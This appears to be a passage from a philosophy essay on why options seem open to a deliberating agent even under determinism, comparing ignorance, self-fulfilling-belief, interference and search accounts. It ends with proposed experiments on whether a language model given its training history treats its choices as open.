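Now suppose Ted has a file that records every event that shaped him, together with the laws of nature, and he is certain it is accurate. Deriving his choice from the file would take a year, but he has only the fifteen minutes of half-time to decide. If the file entails that he will go to the fridge, then staying on the sofa isn't epistemically possible for him on Kment's definition, because things he is certain of rule it out. But Ted doesn't know this, so he will weigh both options as usual. He also satisfies Pereboom's openness condition, since he doesn't believe that staying is inconsistent with anything he takes as settled.

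Staying is still possible for Ted in a restricted sense, if we leave out the beliefs whose consequences he hasn't worked out. Someone could defend the omission claim by saying the file isn't part of his self-model until he uses it. This answers the example but changes the claim, which is now that the options seem open because Ted hasn't derived his choice, whether or not he has the information to do so.

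It is also unclear what a full history would contain, because reading the file is itself an event in Ted's life and might affect what he does. If the file stops when he opens it, it leaves out this possible cause of his choice. If it continues, it has to describe his reaction to a file that contains that description.

### Ignorance as part of the explanation

*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) surveys explanations of this kind and describes an "ignorance account" based on the work of Levi and Kapitan. On this account, an agent must be ignorant of what she will decide and do to appear free to deliberate, and this ignorance partly explains why she appears free. Neither Levi nor Kapitan holds exactly this view, and Fernandes presents it as promising without defending it in full. She requires only that each option be a serious possibility, so an agent can have credences about what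 she will choose.

The ignorance account fits the cases of Ted's file and Anna's habits. Ted's options stay open because he hasn't worked out what he will do, and Anna's options close if she becomes certain. The omission claim adds to this account a hypothesis about why agents are ignorant. That hypothesis may often be true of people, but the account doesn't depend on it.

Ignorance alone can't explain the sense of openness. Ted doesn't know whether he will sneeze in the next minute, and nothing in his self-model settles it. Both possibilities are epistemically open, but neither seems to him like something he could choose. For sneezing to seem like a choice, he would need to believe that deciding to sneeze would make him sneeze, which is the sort of belief that Pereboom's efficacy condition requires. The sense of openness might come from having several epistemically possible futures and believing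 that one's decision makes a difference.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives an example that supports the same conclusion. You can predict that you will lose a match, or you can decide to throw it, and either way you end up believing that you will lose. Your belief about the result therefore doesn't show whether you have made a choice or a forecast.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

David Velleman explains apparent freedom without assuming ignorance. In *Epistemic freedom* (1989), he defines epistemic freedom as being able to affirm any of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong. He thinks people sometimes have this freedom about their own actions and mistake it for a freedom that determinism would exclude.

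Fernandes explains how this works with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. According to Velleman, agents have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. This gives Tamsin an extra motive to do whatever she expects to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her motivation to go to bed has a strength of 5, her motivation to read has a strength of 5.5, and the extra motive adds 1:

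- If she believes that she will go to bed, the motives are 6 for bed and 5.5 for reading, so she goes to bed.
- If she believes that she will read, they are 5 for bed and 6.5 for reading, so she reads.

If an agent is choosing between two acts, and believing that she will do either one would cause her to do it, then she can believe either and be right. Velleman identifies her decision with a belief of this kind, provided that she knows it is self-fulfilling.

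In the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton quotes Velleman's distinction between two ways the future might be open. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't determine a single outcome. It is epistemically open if there is no single way we must describe it to describe it correctly. The future could be epistemically open even if determinism is true.

On this account, Tamsin's options would stay open even if she were given her full history. Velleman adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe about a doctor who predicts where a nurse will take a patient. The doctor's evidence, taken together, may prove that the patient will go to a particular room. But part of that evidence shows that the nurse will follow whatever the doctor predicts, so the doctor would also have been right if he had named another room. Similarly, Tamsin might have conclusive evidence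 that she will go to bed and still know that if she believed she would read, she would read.

Joyce and the philosopher Jenann Ismael have proposed a variant in which the belief is the decision rather than its cause. They compare it to a promise. When Ben says "I hereby promise", his words make it true that he promises, so he doesn't need evidence about whether he will promise. Fernandes groups this view with Velleman's because both hold that evidence about a decision doesn't constrain the agent in making it.

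These accounts differ from the ignorance account on a simple case. Suppose a reliable informant tells Tamsin that she will go to bed, and she believes it. On Velleman's account, she can still sensibly deliberate about whether to go, but on the ignorance account she can't if the information rules out reading instead.

Fernandes gives several reasons to reject Velleman's explanation of why decisions seem free. One is that it applies equally to some beliefs that people form from testimony, and it shouldn't. If Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed, she may believe him, and that belief may be what leads her to go. The belief is self-fulfilling, and she might know this, but she formed it by trusting his prediction.

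A more serious problem is that knowing a belief would be true if you formed it doesn't give you a good reason to form it. Tamsin's son Carlo is wondering what Santa will bring him. Whenever he has believed he would get a particular toy, within reason, his mother has found out and bought it. So he could believe that he will get a bear, or that he will get a train, and be right either way. But he has no evidence yet for either belief, and forming one because it would be pleasant is wishful thinking. Learning that his mother buys the presents doesn't change this.

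Velleman could answer that openness depends on the justification Carlo or Tamsin would have after forming the belief. Fernandes replies that this explains openness only if the agent can form the belief in the first place. In her example, Raamy is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim in a river full of crocodiles, he would do it. But he is too frightened even to imagine swimming there, and he knows this, so the option doesn't seem open to him. Similarly, if Yun believed she was going to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, she would have the concept of an eigenvalue and would manage it. But she lacks the concept and doesn't understand the request.

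To exclude these cases, Velleman has to say in what sense an agent *could* form each belief. If he means that the belief is compatible with everything else the agent believes, he has adopted an ignorance account. If he relies on an ability to form beliefs at will, he has assumed something very close to the apparent freedom he set out to explain.

The numerical example raises a further difficulty. If Tamsin's motivation to go to bed were only 3, she would read regardless of what she believed, since believing that she would go to bed would raise it only to 4. That belief would be false, so she would have no epistemic freedom about going to bed. Fernandes reports that Velleman accepts a related consequence, that people can't decide on actions they are very strongly motivated to take. Yet a very thirsty person who goes to the fridge still seems to decide to go.

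These objections count against Velleman's explanation, but they don't prove that the ignorance account is right about Tamsin and the reliable informant. Someone who is told what she will do may become sure of it and still think she would do something else if she preferred to. Whether the other option still *appears* available to her is partly a psychological question, which arguments about justification can't settle.

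### Predictions that interfere with themselves

Ismael also offers an explanation based on what happens when a system represents a world that contains it. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael imagines a computer that stores every available fact. Someone types in the question "Is the answer to this question that's about to be displayed 'no'?" If the computer displays "yes", the correct answer was "no", and vice versa. Another computer could answer the question correctly, and so could this one at any other time. More data about the world, or about the computer's own manufacture, wouldn't help.

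In *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael (2024) calls this "interference" and distinguishes it from two more familiar problems. If an obstacle blocks your view, there is a fact behind it that you don't know. If attaching a gauge lets air out of a tyre, the reading doesn't match the pressure the tyre had before. In interference, by contrast, the fact depends on how you represent it, as when an election forecast changes how people vote.

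People can interfere with predictions of their own choices. In one of Ismael's examples, you agonise all night over a big decision and choose the conservative option. Your partner then claims to have predicted it, which annoys you so much that you switch to the other. Any prediction you hear gives you something new to act on. Ismael concludes that agents can't treat their own futures as fixed objects of knowledge, and that this explains why the future seems open.

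How much this explains depends on how an agent responds to predictions. Suppose a friend tells Ted either "you'll go to the fridge" or "you'll stay on the sofa":

| Ted's response | If the friend predicts the fridge | If the friend predicts the sofa | Which prediction would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prediction | Fridge | Fridge | Only "fridge" |
| Does what the friend predicts | Fridge | Sofa | Either |
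| Does the opposite | Sofa | Fridge | Neither |

Velleman's account describes someone who does what he expects to do, so more than one prediction would be correct. Ismael's examples of negative interference describe someone who does the opposite of what is predicted, so no prediction would be correct. But Ted may ignore what the friend tells him, in which case exactly one prediction is correct, and it stays correct when he hears it. Even then, his options can still seem open to him.

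Ismael would answer that the potential for interference is enough. Even if Ted doesn't defy the prediction, he could use it as a reason to stay on the sofa. This answer relies on what Ted *could* do, so it faces much the same question as Velleman's account. If "could" means Ted would stay if he decided to, the explanation depends on the efficacy of his decision. If it means he doesn't know he will ignore the prediction, the explanation depends on his ignorance.

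Interference may also cause ignorance. Adlam (2024), in *How Do We Observe Relational Observables?*, describes a trade-off in which the more you know about your future, the fewer options you have now. Suppose you know on Monday that on Tuesday you will eat a cake you baked the day before. Then you can't refrain from baking it. So if you are still deliberating on Monday about whether to bake, you can't already reliably know what you will eat on Tuesday.

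Rovelli (2024) argues in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* that nobody can make a true prediction false, since that would be a contradiction. So if an agent is free to defy a prediction, the prediction was unreliable, and in a deterministic world the agent's knowledge must then be incomplete. On this view, an agent does not know what it will choose because the choice depends on what it knows, and this would be so even if it knew its formative history.

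A full history therefore may not give an agent a usable prediction. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael imagines an intelligence that knows the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe. If the intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a device built to do the opposite, its complete information wouldn't help it announce a correct one.

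Ismael resists describing openness as merely a limit on what agents know, because that description assumes the world is complete and waiting to be discovered, whereas an agent's thinking is one of the events that shape it. She reports that one commentator, Zhu, accuses her of moving without justification from an unstable appearance to an unstable fact. The objection has some force. If Ted's friend writes down a prediction and hides it, Ted can't react to it, and it may be perfectly accurate. Interference limits which predictions Ted can stably hold, but it doesn't show that there is no fact for his friend to predict.

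Other critics doubt that interference explains enough. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think that limits on predicting the world from within are probably not enough to explain how things seem to us. In *The practical arrow*, Price argues that an observer can represent itself without being an agent, and that explaining why we can't affect the past requires both the physics and the agent's own direction in time. In the response, Ismael describes Price's example of angels who watch the world without intervening in it. Their thoughts have no effect on what they watch, so there is nothing for them to interfere with.

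### Options that a search has not ruled out

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that "could" marks options that a search has not yet ruled out. On this view, an option seems open because the agent's decision process is still considering it.

Rovelli describes a similar idea using a chess program on a laptop. The laptop works reliably, so the position on the board and the opponent's moves completely determine what it will play. It can't store every possible game, so it works out how the game might continue after each move, compares the results and picks a move. Although that move was already determined before the calculation began, the calculation produces it, and without the calculation the laptop would make no move. The program can therefore consider several possible futures even though there is only one that it will bring about.

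This explanation doesn't require a gap in a self-model, since the program may have no representation of itself. Adding a complete record of how its developers built and trained it wouldn't change the search unless the program used the record to choose its moves. The explanation also doesn't require anything to interfere with a prediction. An engineer could learn the move in advance by running a copy of the program, and the original would still compare the alternatives.

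For openness, "not yet ruled out" means not ruled out as something that would happen if the agent chose it. If Nadia considers vanilla and decides that she would prefer strawberry, she has ruled vanilla out as inferior, but she will probably still think that she could have it. A search also considers things that the agent can't choose. The chess program examines its opponent's possible replies as well as its own moves. Ismael uses two chess players to explain the difference between what an agent can and can't choose. Black predicts White's moves from past regularities and corrects its predictions as the game goes on, but settles its own moves by deliberating about them.

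The search view explains the structure of deliberation better than the omission claim does, since it specifies which options an agent considers and what happens to them as it decides. It is less clear that the view explains a *sense* of openness. The laptop compares possible futures, but Rovelli's description does not imply that any of them appears available to it. One could add that people have a sense of openness because they represent their own search while it is still running. That would bring back a self-model, but one that leaves out the result of the search rather than the agent's past.

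### A language model that reads about its training

AI systems seem well suited to testing these accounts because we can give them information about their origins that people never have about their own. A language model's formative history is largely its training data and the process that adjusted its parameters. The resulting parameters are part of its present state, much as Ted's brain is part of his.

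*On the incoherence of pure self-creation*, a forum post, reproduces an exchange with Claude, Anthropic's language model, about its "soul doc". According to Claude's output, this document is about how training was meant to shape it. Claude can read the document and report that its values seem to match, according to the output, but cannot determine whether training produced its endorsement of those values. Humans, also according to the output, face similar questions but have no access to a training document.

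The user replied with the compatibilist argument that an agent can be autonomous if its values are coherent, if it endorses them on reflection and if they shape its behaviour as it would like, even if they came from outside. The user also cited Galen Strawson's argument that nothing can control its own origin. Claude answered that this helped, and that the relevant question was whether its current values met these standards, not whether it had chosen the conditions that produced them.

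The exchange is about whether Claude's values belong to it, whereas the omission claim is about whether more than one course of action seems available when Claude makes a choice. The two can vary independently. For example, Ted might discover that an advertising campaign gave him his taste for beer and wonder whether the taste is really his, but remain just as undecided about going to the fridge.

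The document is also a weak substitute for a full history because it describes only general values. Knowing that a system values honesty, for example, isn't enough to predict which of several honest answers it will give, so reading the document could leave every such answer epistemically possible. If Claude showed no sign of treating its options as closed, this wouldn't count against the omission claim, because the document doesn't supply the missing premises.

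Claude's reply "that does help" also fits two explanations. The argument may have changed how Claude evaluates its values, or training may have made agreement with a friendly argument likely. The post's writer hopes that later models will train on the exchange and find comfort in it. That would make similar replies from those models harder to interpret, because they might only be repeating the post.

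### Separating reports from the states that drive choices

A system's description of itself can be accurate without playing any part in its choices, and its choices can depend on things it never describes. Suppose training has made a language model favour risky bets. Researchers could find out three different things about it:

- whether it describes itself as inclined to take risks;
- whether it can predict which bet it will choose; and
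- whether the states that lead to its choice include any representation of its training or of the choice to come.

A correct description might come from documents about the model in its training data. Researchers could test whether the model has any special access to itself by giving another model the same documents and comparing the two models' predictions. But the source doesn't matter for the omission claim, because a self-model that contains the relevant history could settle the choice even if the model learned that history from a published report.

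Accurate prediction isn't enough to close an option either. A model that predicts its own choices correctly 90 per cent of the time may still assign some credence to each option. And a correct prediction that it gives when asked may have no effect on how it chooses the rest of the time. Results about self-description and self-prediction therefore bear on whether a system has the premises to derive its choice, but they don't show that it treats its options as open because it lacks those premises.

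Neither the exchange with Claude nor the philosophical arguments test the omission claim as a whole. A full test would have to change the information a system has about its own history while keeping its training, options and payoffs the same. It would also have to measure which histories the system treats as open without relying on its self-reports.

Suppose a system chooses between two options by estimating the value of each. Experimenters could find the internal states that carry these estimates and raise the estimate for the option the system was about to reject. If the system then switches, its choice still depends on comparing the options. If it keeps to the option it predicted it would choose, however the estimates change, it is treating the other option as closed. Experimenters should also ask the system whether both options are available and record its answer, which could differ from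 the result of this test.

They could also give the system a log of its training from which it would take 10,000 steps of calculation to derive its next choice. Some copies would have only 100 steps available, and others 20,000. Another group would get no log, but would see a list of past choices so regular that the next one was certain. The accounts predict different results:

| What the system has | Omission claim | Ignorance account | Velleman's account | Search view |
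|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log and no list | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| The log, but too few steps to use it | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| The log, and it has derived its choice | Closed | Closed | Open | Open while the search continues |
| No log, but a list that makes the choice certain | Open | Closed | Open | Open while the search continues |

The omission claim in the first column is meant literally, as a claim about whether the self-model contains the history. The predictions for Velleman's account assume the system knows that its expectations about its choice tend to be self-fulfilling. To test Ismael's account, the experimenters could train some copies to ignore predictions of their choices, some to follow them and some to defy them. The copies that defy every prediction could never hold a correct one, so they couldn't derive their choice, however many steps they had.

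The second row is the most useful for testing the omission claim, because those copies have their history but not the conclusion that follows from it. If they still compare both options, missing history isn't what keeps the options open. The experimenters would have to check that reading the log doesn't change the system's preferences, perhaps by giving other copies an equally long log from an unrelated system. Even then, the experiment would measure how a system treats its options, and someone could reasonably doubt that anything appears open to it at all. Experimenters could ask human volunteers directly whether their options appear open, but couldn't give them a complete log of what formed them.
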